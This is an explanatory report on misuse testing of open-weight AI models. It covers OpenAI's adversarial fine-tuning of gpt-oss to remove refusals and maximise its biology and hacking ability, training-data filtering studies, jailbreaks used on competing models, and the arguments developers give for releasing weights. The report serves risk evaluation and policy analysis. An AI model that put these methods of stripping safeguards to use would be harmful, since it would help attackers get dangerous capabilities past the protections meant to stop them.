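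A determined attacker might remove a model's refusals and then train it further. The Apertus team does not describe any malicious fine-tuning, which OpenAI tried on gpt-oss, including on biology, so the Apertus results apply less clearly to that attacker than to someone who only removes the refusals.

Xu and colleagues describe the main defence against misuse as "capability limitations, rather than alignment", meaning that they think the models are not good enough to be dangerous. They also argue that tests on making biological and nuclear weapons matter for frontier models but are not a primary concern for a medium-sized one. The argument is reasonable for a model with 70 billion parameters, but not for Kimi, which has 40 times as many. It will also become less convincing for Apertus if later versions improve.

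### Filtering biology out of the training data

A developer of a more capable model could try to keep it from learning about dangerous subjects in particular by filtering its training data. The best-known test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They used a list of suspicious terms and a classifier to find and remove documents related to biological threats, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the remaining text, and compared them with a model trained on the unfiltered text.

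*The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer on open weights and biosecurity, summarises the results. The filtered models scored close to random guessing on questions about biological threats, while their general abilities held up. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text about biological threats, roughly the length of 2,000 books. The models still scored well below the unfiltered one.

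Refusals usually disappear after far less training than this, so the result is encouraging. It also suggests that timing matters, since O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before training began, whereas Moonshot filtered it only for the later stages of Kimi's training. Filtering may suit biology better than hacking, because most language model users don't need details about making pathogens dangerous. It would mainly disadvantage researchers who study infectious disease.

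The method failed when the prompt included the missing information, for example from a search tool, because the filtered models could still understand and use it. Filtering worked better when combined with circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous material. But no defence in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

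This weakness matters more for the leading models. Kimi K3.1 Pro can take in a million tokens at once, the equivalent of several long textbooks, and Moonshot designed it to search and use tools. With filtering, an attacker would have to find the right documents instead of relying on what the model already knows, but the model could still explain a difficult paper or connect the findings of several.

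It is also unclear how well the results apply to much larger models. Kimi has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the study, and a stronger model may use the ordinary biology that remains to work out some of what the filter removed. The study's questions mostly tested knowledge, so the results are weak evidence of how well a filtered model would help with practical work. Later evidence is mixed, with one version of filtering producing a poor result on gpt-oss.

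A developer's statement that it filtered hazardous biology from its training data therefore needs evidence. The most useful evidence would be the model's scores with its refusals removed, measured before and after fine-tuning on the missing subject, and with relevant documents in the prompt. Publishing the training data would also help, because outsiders could look for material that the filter missed. The Apertus team publishes its training datasets, so outsiders can check how much dangerous biology the models were trained on.

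## How did OpenAI test gpt-oss for misuse before releasing it?

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. Before the release, it trained a copy of the larger model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking tasks, then measured how dangerous it had become. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in July that the models needed more safety tests, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*.

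In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company sets out to answer three questions:

- Does gpt-oss-120b, as released, reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry, in hacking, or in speeding up AI research?
- Could an attacker fine-tune it to reach High in biology and chemistry or in hacking?
- Would releasing it significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology?

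OpenAI answered no to all three. High is a capability threshold in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could manage without the model.

The result for the released model is the least useful for judging open weights, because it partly reflects refusals. The model scored zero on one set of questions about biological weapons because it declined to answer, but it knew a good deal once OpenAI had trained the refusals away. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this and criticises earlier releases, including versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, for estimating harm from refusals alone.

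### How OpenAI made a malicious version

The researchers first decided to imitate a technically skilled team of attackers with good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They assumed this team could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further.

This budget is generous because it would let the imagined attacker spend about as much on computing as the original training run would cost. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly $4 million to $6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 an hour. The attacker mainly lacks the expertise to repeat that run.

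OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. The model's scores on general science questions held up, so the training did not damage its other abilities.

For biology, the researchers continued the reinforcement learning while the model used a web browser, because browsing had substantially improved earlier OpenAI models' results on biological risk tests. They also trained it on questions from biology experts. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they added training on this task.

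For hacking, the model worked as an agent with a command line, ordinary security tools and a browser. The researchers trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve hidden text. Many of these puzzles have published solutions, so the researchers blocked the websites containing those solutions. They reserved a set of professional-level challenges for the final test.

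OpenAI trained the malicious versions with the methods it uses for its own reasoning models, and few attackers could match that training. It has not released these versions. It made them only from gpt-oss-120b, on the reasonable assumption that the smaller model would be less capable.

### What the biology tests found

OpenAI's researchers used four main tests of biological knowledge:

- **Tacit Knowledge** has multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that people usually pick up by working in the field.
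- **Gryphon Free Response** asks for long answers about the stages of making a biological threat. OpenAI wrote it with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific.
- **ProtocolQA** describes a failed experiment based on a published laboratory procedure and asks how to fix it.
- **TroubleshootingBench** does the same with procedures that biologists wrote down from their own work and that are not available online.

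Wallace and colleagues present most of the scores as charts, so the model scores below come from an online summary of the paper, Paper Notes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They are consistent with the paper's text except in one case, discussed below. All figures are percentages. Where OpenAI gives two expert baselines, the table shows both.

| Model | Tacit Knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
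|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| The same, with browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| The same, with browsing and biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
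| OpenAI o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 63 and 80 | about 20 | 42 and 54 | 36.4 |

Most of the improvement came from removing the refusals and adding a browser. The biology training added between 0.3 and 4.6 points, depending on the test. Specialists would therefore gain little from months of extra training, which is reassuring. The results are less reassuring about everyone else, because removing refusals takes far less skill than OpenAI assumed an attacker would have, and gpt-oss can already use a browser when downloaded.

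Relative to experts, gpt-oss also did much better on knowledge than on troubleshooting. With its refusals removed, it scored three times the expert baseline on the Gryphon questions, but even the fully trained version scored about half the higher expert baseline on ProtocolQA. A good written answer about a procedure may still be of little help to a beginner who can't tell why an experiment failed.

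The maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss beat the best open-weight competitor by 7.3 points on TroubleshootingBench, 4.4 on ProtocolQA and 1.1 on Tacit Knowledge, but trailed it by 5.3 on the Gryphon questions. Wallace and colleagues consider TroubleshootingBench the only test where the model's lead over all three competitors exceeds statistical noise. That test has 52 questions, so a 7.3-point lead is about four questions.

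Even these leads come from a comparison that favours gpt-oss, because its competitors had neither a browser nor any malicious training. OpenAI used jailbreaks to get past their refusals on the Gryphon questions, a cruder method than training the refusals away. A fairer comparison uses gpt-oss with its refusals removed but without a browser. That version led only on TroubleshootingBench, by 5.3 points, and was well behind the best competitor on Tacit Knowledge and the Gryphon questions. The unequal treatment therefore strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss did not significantly advance open-weight models in biology.

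The conclusion also depended partly on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking when they came out during testing. Adding them cut the malicious model's lead on Tacit Knowledge from 7.0 points to 1.1.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, ran further tests on pathogens, molecular biology and virology. On average, the malicious gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. SecureBio also gave the model longer design tasks and had people test it manually. Overall, it found gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3. SecureBio finished before the new Kimi and Qwen models came out, so OpenAI compared gpt-oss with them itself.

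### Whether data filtering helped

To limit what gpt-oss learned about weapons, OpenAI reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters on the pretraining data and cut several biology datasets by about half. To check the effect of halving the biology data, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. They removed the refusals from both models, and gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

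Halving the data therefore seems to have achieved little. Wallace and colleagues infer from this that an attacker might also gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. But that inference applies to ordinary biology, of which gpt-oss had already seen plenty, and less to the hazardous documents that the CBRN filters removed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that putting those documents back could make the model more capable, but they did not try it. The comparison is also a poor test of filtering in general, since O'Brien and colleagues removed the relevant documents much more thoroughly in *Deep Ignorance* and got better results.

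### What the hacking tests found

Malicious training made much less difference to hacking ability. The trained model's score on the professional capture-the-flag challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and was three points below o3's. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts.

A harder test used five simulated networks, where the model had to plan an attack and carry it out in a series of steps. No model, including o3, completed any of the five unaided. OpenAI's two documents differ on what happened when the models received a rough plan. According to the model card, they still failed, but Wallace and colleagues, who tested a slightly earlier version of gpt-oss, write that the models scored zero "unless they were given hints". All five networks were simpler than a real company's.

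The methods that had worked for biology helped little with hacking. The released gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up useful information in only 4%. Most failures came from weaknesses that would hurt the model on any long task, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

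The researchers also tried training the model on successful solutions from a stronger OpenAI model and having it choose the best of several next steps. None of these additions raised the score by more than four percentage points.

Since attackers can retry, Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts the model would need to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They fitted this formula to its results, where *k* is the number of attempts:

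success rate (%) = 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*))

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *α* describes how similar the attempts are. If *α* is 1, the attempts are independent. If *α* is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, and extra attempts help less. The fitted curve reaches 75% at 367 attempts.

That many attempts would be practical for a well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws on its own computers, but risky against a live system whose owner might notice. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates well beyond the 16 attempts per challenge that OpenAI ran.

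### How the results led to a release decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either biology and chemistry or hacking. The model card gives this conclusion without the group's detailed reasoning, but the published results suggest that the group relied on a comparison with o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss generally scored lower than o3, so it should be below High too.

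The argument had a wide margin for error on hacking, because OpenAI considered even its best released models well below its High capability threshold. A model that can't complete an easy simulated attack also clearly lacks some of the skills needed for a real one.

In biology, the malicious gpt-oss came much closer to OpenAI's High threshold. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, describes o3 as close to that threshold, and OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product from July 2025, as High in biology. The malicious gpt-oss scored within about a point of o3 on Tacit Knowledge and the Gryphon questions. Wallace and colleagues report it one point ahead of o3 on Tacit Knowledge, but o3 is ahead in the model card and Paper Notes.

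The case for treating gpt-oss as safer than o3 therefore rested mainly on laboratory troubleshooting. gpt-oss scored 11 points below o3 on ProtocolQA and 6.5 points below it on TroubleshootingBench, and both models scored below the experts. OpenAI adds that gpt-oss works only with text, which limits its usefulness in a laboratory, where much of the evidence is visual. An attacker could partly get around this limit by having another model describe the images.

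Outsiders cannot check how close gpt-oss came to High, because OpenAI has not published what a model must score to reach it. Wallace and colleagues write that the company decides through "a holistic process" in which it also considers threat models and available safeguards. Judgement is unavoidable when no test measures the risk directly, but relying on it makes it hard to tell whether OpenAI held gpt-oss to the same standard as its hosted models.

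The comparison with other open-weight models also supported release. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, and they considered this marginal risk small. They also warned against relying on marginal risk alone, since a series of releases could each add a little capability and eventually reach High without any single release standing out.

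### What the outside experts reviewed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method before it finished the work. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, private details about the training data and the results of an earlier trial on o4-mini, and they met with the researchers for an hour. This was more useful than a review of finished results because their advice could still change the experiments on gpt-oss.

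METR reports that the review was limited to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and would improve either the tests or the effort to bring out dangerous abilities. OpenAI also had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days, with data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should release it. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says it removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

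The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked highly urgent. Substantial changes included adding the training data on laboratory mistakes, creating TroubleshootingBench, replacing an outdated virology test and trying stronger ways of running the hacking agent. OpenAI also separated failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability, which makes the table above much easier to interpret.

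METR points out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four existing biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA, so that test could decide whether a model counted as High. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had made models look better than they were, so OpenAI corrected it and reran every model. Results on TroubleshootingBench supported the ProtocolQA finding, since o3 and gpt-oss also fell below the expert baseline there.

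OpenAI declined three of the urgent recommendations and published its reasons:

- **Let the model make several attempts and keep the best in every test.** OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little from repeating the rest.
- **Drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High.** The test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI thought that removing it would leave a major gap.
- **Estimate what someone could do with a closed model and gpt-oss together, using gpt-oss wherever the closed model refuses.** OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse its test questions, so the results would reveal little.

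The last reply is correct about OpenAI's tests only because most of them use harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Real attackers would ask dangerous questions, which closed models refuse much more often. Attackers could use a strong closed model for the innocent-looking parts of a project and gpt-oss for the rest. OpenAI's results do not show how much this combination would help.

METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI counts nine of METR's as adopted, while METR counts eight. METR considers one of its six urgent requests only partly met. It had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. When METR raised this again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. OpenAI did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Setting a threshold before testing is good practice, but the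 public benefits little if it cannot see the threshold or when OpenAI set it.

OpenAI carried out five of METR's seven requests to improve the fine-tuning, but two of its six requests for further tests. The short deadline may explain some of the difference, since a new biology test takes time to build.

### Whether the fine-tuning found the worst case

Wallace and colleagues' estimate of what their title calls "worst-case" risk is a lower bound, because they measured the most that one very capable team achieved. They acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and incomplete. The hacking set, for example, covered cryptography puzzles well but had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also gave the model simple tools, although other researchers had found that software that divides a long attack among several agents can improve results.

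This matters most for hacking, where the model often failed because it managed time badly or gave up early. Better agent software can correct some of that without further training. OpenAI's researchers gained little from having the model imitate a stronger one in 2025, but someone working today could use solutions from far more capable models. Both make the hacking estimate look low. However, the model completed none of the simulated networks unaided, so they would still have to improve it a great deal.

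The biology estimate seems more reliable. Training aimed directly at the skill ProtocolQA tests raised the score by only 2.6 points, leaving it about 26 points below the higher expert baseline. Taking the model's most common answer over many attempts did not help on the two biology tests where the researchers tried it. Better search tools and the missing pretraining documents could raise the score further, but nothing in the results suggests that a little more of the same training would make gpt-oss an expert troubleshooter.

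In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi et al. (2025) use case studies of safeguards against fine-tuning to show that evaluations can easily make a defence look more durable than it is. OpenAI's study measured capability rather than the durability of safeguards, which OpenAI removed without difficulty. But the study has a similar weakness, because one team's failure to raise a score does not prove that others would fail.

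OpenAI was probably better at malicious training than most attackers, but like any developer hoping to release a model, it had an incentive to get low scores. That makes the outside review valuable, because METR and the other reviewers pushed for stronger training and OpenAI mostly agreed. A published figure for the computing used in the malicious training would also help, since Wallace and colleagues give the attacker's budget as an assumption and OpenAI left cost estimates for later.

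OpenAI defines High capability in biology by how much a model helps novices, but it compared gpt-oss with experts answering written questions. A trial with novices, like the one Gupta and colleagues ran, would have measured that help more directly, but it would have taken longer and involved giving participants a model that OpenAI had deliberately made more dangerous.

METR notes that the review also did not cover teams with more resources than OpenAI assumed attackers would have. A biology start-up could retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the retrained model, and a malicious user could then download it without paying for any of the training.

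### What the comparison with o3 is worth now

Closed models are now far more capable than o3. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and hacking. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical, the level above High, in hacking. OpenAI believes that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

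None of this makes gpt-oss more capable than it was. If o3 was below the High capability threshold in 2025 and the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss was below o3, the conclusion that gpt-oss was below High still holds, though later tools might add to what it can do. gpt-oss also adds less marginal risk now that people can download much stronger models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

gpt-oss could remain attractive to an attacker partly because of the hardware it runs on. The larger model fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes, while Kimi K3.1 Pro is far too big for either. Someone with one good computer would be choosing between gpt-oss and other small models.

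OpenAI argued that its model was weaker than the best closed model, which was useful evidence in 2025 because OpenAI had judged that closed model to be below High. Other developers cannot simply reuse this argument in 2026, because a model could trail the best closed ones by a wide margin and still be High itself. They now need to compare their models directly with a threshold, or with an older model whose level they know. Wallace and colleagues anticipated this problem when they wrote that even small open models might reach High if progress continued.

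### Whether anyone has repeated the method

There is little sign that another developer has repeated the full method for a major open-weight release. Neither the Apertus team nor Moonshot AI describes doing so, though Moonshot's unfiltered version of Kimi K3.1 Pro provides partial evidence about hacking misuse.

Meta has published a detailed safety assessment of an open-weight model since gpt-oss was released. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Song, Ney and colleagues (2026) cover hacking, chemical and biological risks, and the model's own harmful tendencies. They cite the gpt-oss model card, so they knew of OpenAI's approach, but the citation doesn't show that they followed it by training their own model to be malicious.

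OpenAI released two more open-weight models later in 2025, called gpt-oss-safeguard. According to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety*, they are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss that check whether messages comply with a safety policy written by the user. The original tests provide some evidence about these models, because OpenAI had already estimated what a well-funded team could make from the same weights. The tests would not provide this evidence about a new open-weight model with different pretraining.

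Independent researchers have made the basic part of the test easier to repeat. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, provides software that compares a model's dangerous capabilities before and after someone removes its safeguards. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the difference grew with model size. Refusal rates are therefore likely to be most misleading for the largest models.

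*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) calls testing under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". It also lists changes a downloader could make that OpenAI's study did not cover, such as editing the weights directly or merging two models. Cost may discourage developers from following this advice. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 24 times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b, so fine-tuning it the same way would cost far more, although a company that has just trained such a model already has the computers and staff to do it.

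## How do developers justify releasing weights?

OpenAI's main reason for publishing gpt-oss was that the model fell below its High capability threshold. Other developers argue that a release adds little to what attackers can already download, that defenders need open access, that they have reduced the model's dangerous abilities, or that openness is valuable enough to justify some risk. Most combine several of these arguments, which sometimes conflict. For instance, a developer that wants defenders to have good hacking tools works against that aim when it removes hacking ability from its model.

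### The model is below a dangerous threshold

One argument for releasing weights is that the model can't give a novice substantial help with a weapon, even after an attacker removes its refusals and trains it further. If so, publishing it would be safe regardless of what other developers have released. The Apertus team argued along these lines when it named "capability limitations" as its main defence.

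A developer needs a wider safety margin for open weights than for a hosted model, because it can't withdraw them. Search tools and agent software keep improving after release, so a model just below the threshold on release day could cross it a year later without any change to its weights.

People outside the company also need to be able to understand the threshold. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises one such release test as a shifting standard, tied to the company's internal framework and applied without external oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without comparable evaluations. They may also have judged their models safe, but the public had to rely on the companies' word.

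The leading open-weight developers may soon be unable to make this argument about hacking. OpenAI treated its whole GPT-5.6 family as High in July 2026. The same month, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that lag holds, open-weight models with hacking ability similar to GPT-5.6's should appear between November 2026 and February 2027.

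### The release adds little to what is already available

The usual alternative is to assess marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds compared with closed models and other existing technologies. The *International AI Safety Report* described broad agreement by January 2025 that people should judge the risks of openness this way.

The reasoning is sound for a single release decision. If two models are equally good at writing exploits and one is already on Hugging Face, withholding the other barely hinders attackers, but it deprives companies of a model they wanted for ordinary programming.

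The comparison has to cover more than test scores. A model that matches the best existing one but runs on a laptop makes the same ability available to many more people. Two models with equal scores may also fail at different tasks, so an attacker with both could do more than an attacker with only one.

The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* rejects marginal-risk reasoning on moral grounds. It concedes that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes an acceptable excuse, but hardly when the activity puts everyone's lives at risk. It also calls the reasoning anti-cooperative, because developers should be coordinating to avoid building dangerous systems at all. This criticism applies more to the norm than to any one company, since a company often can't reduce the danger by abstaining alone.

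Maier summarises two aims that Moonshot AI gave when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The first is to avoid publishing weights that push out the "absolute frontier of cyber capability", and the second is for open cyber capability to rise progressively. The first aim could mean staying behind the best model of any kind or only behind the best open-weight model. Constantin uses the second meaning, describing the aim as not pushing the limits of freely available models. But open capability can't rise unless some releases beat every earlier open-weight model, so the two aims are compatible only if "absolute frontier" includes closed models.

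That makes the first aim fairly permissive. A developer could publish a model far more dangerous than anything available for download, as long as a closed model was more capable still. The second aim is supposed to prevent such jumps, but Moonshot set no numerical limit for it. On Moonshot's own exploit test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored more than twice as high as Kimi K3, whose weights came out about three months earlier. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash had already scored higher, so Moonshot can say that Kimi did not cause the jump in the capabilities of downloadable models.

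AISI's tests cast some doubt on Moonshot's assurance that Kimi trailed closed models released at least three months earlier. Kimi matched Claude Mythos 5, which was about four months old when Kimi launched. AISI regards Mythos 5 as representative of the most capable closed models in June. Moonshot could still be right if another closed model from before late July was stronger, or if Kimi did worse on other kinds of attack.

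Developers should compare a new model's benefits, like its risks, with those of models that are already available. If a new model helps attackers little because a similar one is already available, it probably helps defenders little too. A developer can avoid this problem by showing that the model is much better at harmless work and no better at dangerous work. Moonshot's results suggest that this is hard to achieve with programming.

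### How small additions compound

A simple calculation shows the force of Wallace and colleagues' warning about a series of small additions. Suppose developers agree that each new model may exceed the best existing open-weight model by 5% on some measure of dangerous capability. If the best model starts at 100 and every release uses the full allowance, the level after *n* releases is:

level = 100 × 1.05^*n*

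| Releases | Best open-weight model | Rise over the previous best | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105.0 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 127.6 | 5% | 28% |
| 8 | 147.7 | 5% | 48% |
| 9 | 155.1 | 5% | 55% |
| 10 | 162.9 | 5% | 63% |

If each release raises the level by 5% over the previous one, ten releases raise it by 63% and fifteen more than double it. If a new model took the lead every month, the doubling would take 15 months. Each developer could still truthfully describe its own contribution as small, because none would have added more than 5%.

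Real progress is less regular. Many releases don't beat the best existing model, and a 5% higher test score doesn't mean 5% more harm. But risk can also rise with successive releases without developers agreeing on any allowance, because their tests can't detect small differences. On a test with a few dozen tasks, a model that is 5% better will often be indistinguishable from its predecessor. If every developer treats "no significant difference" as "no added risk", each release can add as much risk as the test fails to detect.

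The least careful developer also sets the baseline for everyone else, so under a pure marginal-risk rule, only the first company to release a dangerous model has to justify doing so. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash before it had published a risk policy, and Moonshot could then point to V4.1-Flash's higher score when it released Kimi.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls relying on comparisons with earlier open-weight releases a "slippery slope" and warns that using existing models as the baseline for measuring added risk could let overall risk grow exponentially. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is the technology people had before modern AI, such as that of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Developers' safety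 policies are inconsistent, and often unclear, about which one they use.

In the example above, the tenth release adds 5% measured against the post-AI baseline, but 63% measured against a baseline fixed at the start, or more if the first model was already an improvement on having no AI. Developers could report both figures with little effort, and readers could then see the accumulated rise as well as the latest step.

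### Three replies to the objection

**Fixed thresholds** don't move when somebody releases a new model. If the danger level in the example is 150, the eighth model passes at 147.7 and the ninth fails at 155.1, although each added 5% over the one before. This works well until someone releases a model above the threshold. After that, a developer who keeps to the threshold must withhold its own model while attackers use a competitor's, and will be tempted to argue about marginal risk again.

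**Comparison with closed models**, as in Moonshot's first aim, limits how capable an open release can be, but the limit rises as closed models improve. If the best closed model starts at 200 and also improves by 5% each round, it reaches 310 by the ninth round. The open-weight model, at 155, is then half as capable but has already passed the danger level. Staying behind closed models therefore determines when a dangerous ability becomes downloadable, but doesn't prevent its release.

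People can use a closed model only through the company's filters, so its existence doesn't mean that attackers already have its full abilities. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive testing, a third-party audit and continuous monitoring for open releases that are more capable than the best closed models. But a release that only approaches that level could need similar care, because it may give people their first unfiltered access to such abilities.

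The best reason to value a lag is that it gives **defenders time to prepare**. *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the gap between closed and open models at about six months. It argues that closed models, if they are trustworthy by then, could use that time to warn people about dangers and plan a response. AISI likewise describes the gap as advance notice of when abilities will become available without a closed developer's protections. Its estimate of the gap on cyber tasks fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, and its later results suggest that the gap has stayed about the same since.

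The value of those months depends on what people do with them. Software companies can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools, although many customers will install the fixes late. In biology, six months is a short time to develop a vaccine or change how an industry screens its orders. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* points to protections outside the model, such as cybersecurity firms that close vulnerabilities and suppliers that control fertiliser and synthetic DNA. These would work against misuse of any model, open or closed. But a developer that relies on them should check that they exist and are ready, which comparing model scores can't establish.

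### Defenders and researchers gain from open access

Moonshot argues that open access helps defenders, such as teams auditing old code that rarely gets a security review. The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) makes a broader case for wide access in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. He argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can use AI to check it before release. He also thinks skilled attackers can already break into any organisation they choose, so defenders have more to gain from a new tool.

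Saxe also argues that attackers prefer open-weight models because the companies behind closed models monitor and block attackers. Attackers can remove an open-weight model's safety training and fine-tune it for attacks, which can make it more useful to them than a closed model. His argument supports wide, monitored access to closed models more directly than it supports publishing weights. He does want American laboratories to publish more weights, but partly because he thinks abandoning the market for leading open-weight models is risky.

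Open weights give defenders advantages that a hosted model can't. Defenders can examine confidential code on their own machines and adapt the model to unusual systems. They also avoid the refusals that stopped Hugging Face from using American models to investigate its own break-in. *Public Safety*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US government agency NTIA, gives an early example in SecurityBERT, a threat-detection model designed to protect privacy and built by fine-tuning an open model. The agency also thought that offensive ability could help defenders imitate realistic attackers. Its caution that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally still applies.

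Events so far have not settled whether defenders or attackers gain more. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, revisits his claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos had leaked in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable, had been available for over a month without much visible harm. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed in October. Lambert largely stands by his view but is now nervous about it, and he doubts that "fine" describes an expensive and disruptive change in how companies maintain software.

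A rise in vulnerability disclosures is ambiguous evidence because it could come from defenders finding and reporting more flaws or from attackers exploiting more of them. It also doesn't show whether people used open or closed models. Lambert makes a fair point that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from Firefox users who visited it, but a criminal would still need to attract visitors. A capable criminal group may find that easier than developing the exploit.

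The argument that open weights help defenders is much weaker for biological and chemical weapons. A security team can repair a program with the same knowledge an attacker would use to break it, but instructions for spreading a pathogen don't help a hospital make its patients immune. Vaccine researchers do benefit from models that are good at biology, but most could work with a model that lacks the most hazardous details.

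### The developer has reduced the hazardous capability

Some developers justify release by saying they first reduced what their models offer attackers. Moonshot and MiniMax both cut their models' hacking abilities before offering them to the public, and OpenAI filtered material about weapons out of gpt-oss's training data. This argument can succeed where the others fail, because the developers claim to be giving attackers less. But the reduction has to be large enough to matter, and Moonshot's own comparison showed only a small one.

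The argument also conflicts with the argument from defence. If auditors of old software need a model that can find and exploit flaws, removing that skill makes the model less useful to them. MiniMax addresses this by giving approved institutions a separate Cyber edition. A developer could also reduce abilities that attackers need and defenders mostly don't, such as staying hidden inside a network, while keeping the ability to find flaws. Moonshot's method was less selective and removed security material of all kinds.

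### Openness brings scrutiny, privacy and independence

DeepSeek says it aims to promote "technological inclusivity through openness, transparency, and security". Its December policy gives more specific reasons. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), DeepSeek argues that open weights speed up research and economic innovation, let outsiders verify how a model behaves, and allow organisations to keep their data under local control. It adds that defences customised by users can supplement closed systems, making society less dependent on any single point of failure.

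Outside scrutiny is useful, and independent testers have already found things about open-weight models that the developers did not report. But scrutiny after release cannot fix the copies people have downloaded. A developer could get much of the benefit before release by giving outside experts early access, as the Apertus team did. NTIA also noted that the most exhaustive testing requires not only weights but also training data and code, which most developers withhold.

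Privacy is a strong reason to publish models that people can run themselves. A clinic might run a small model on its own server so that patient records never leave it. Few organisations can do this with a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so many will rent it from a hosting company, which brings back some of the confidentiality concerns. The same privacy also hides attackers' activity from the developer.

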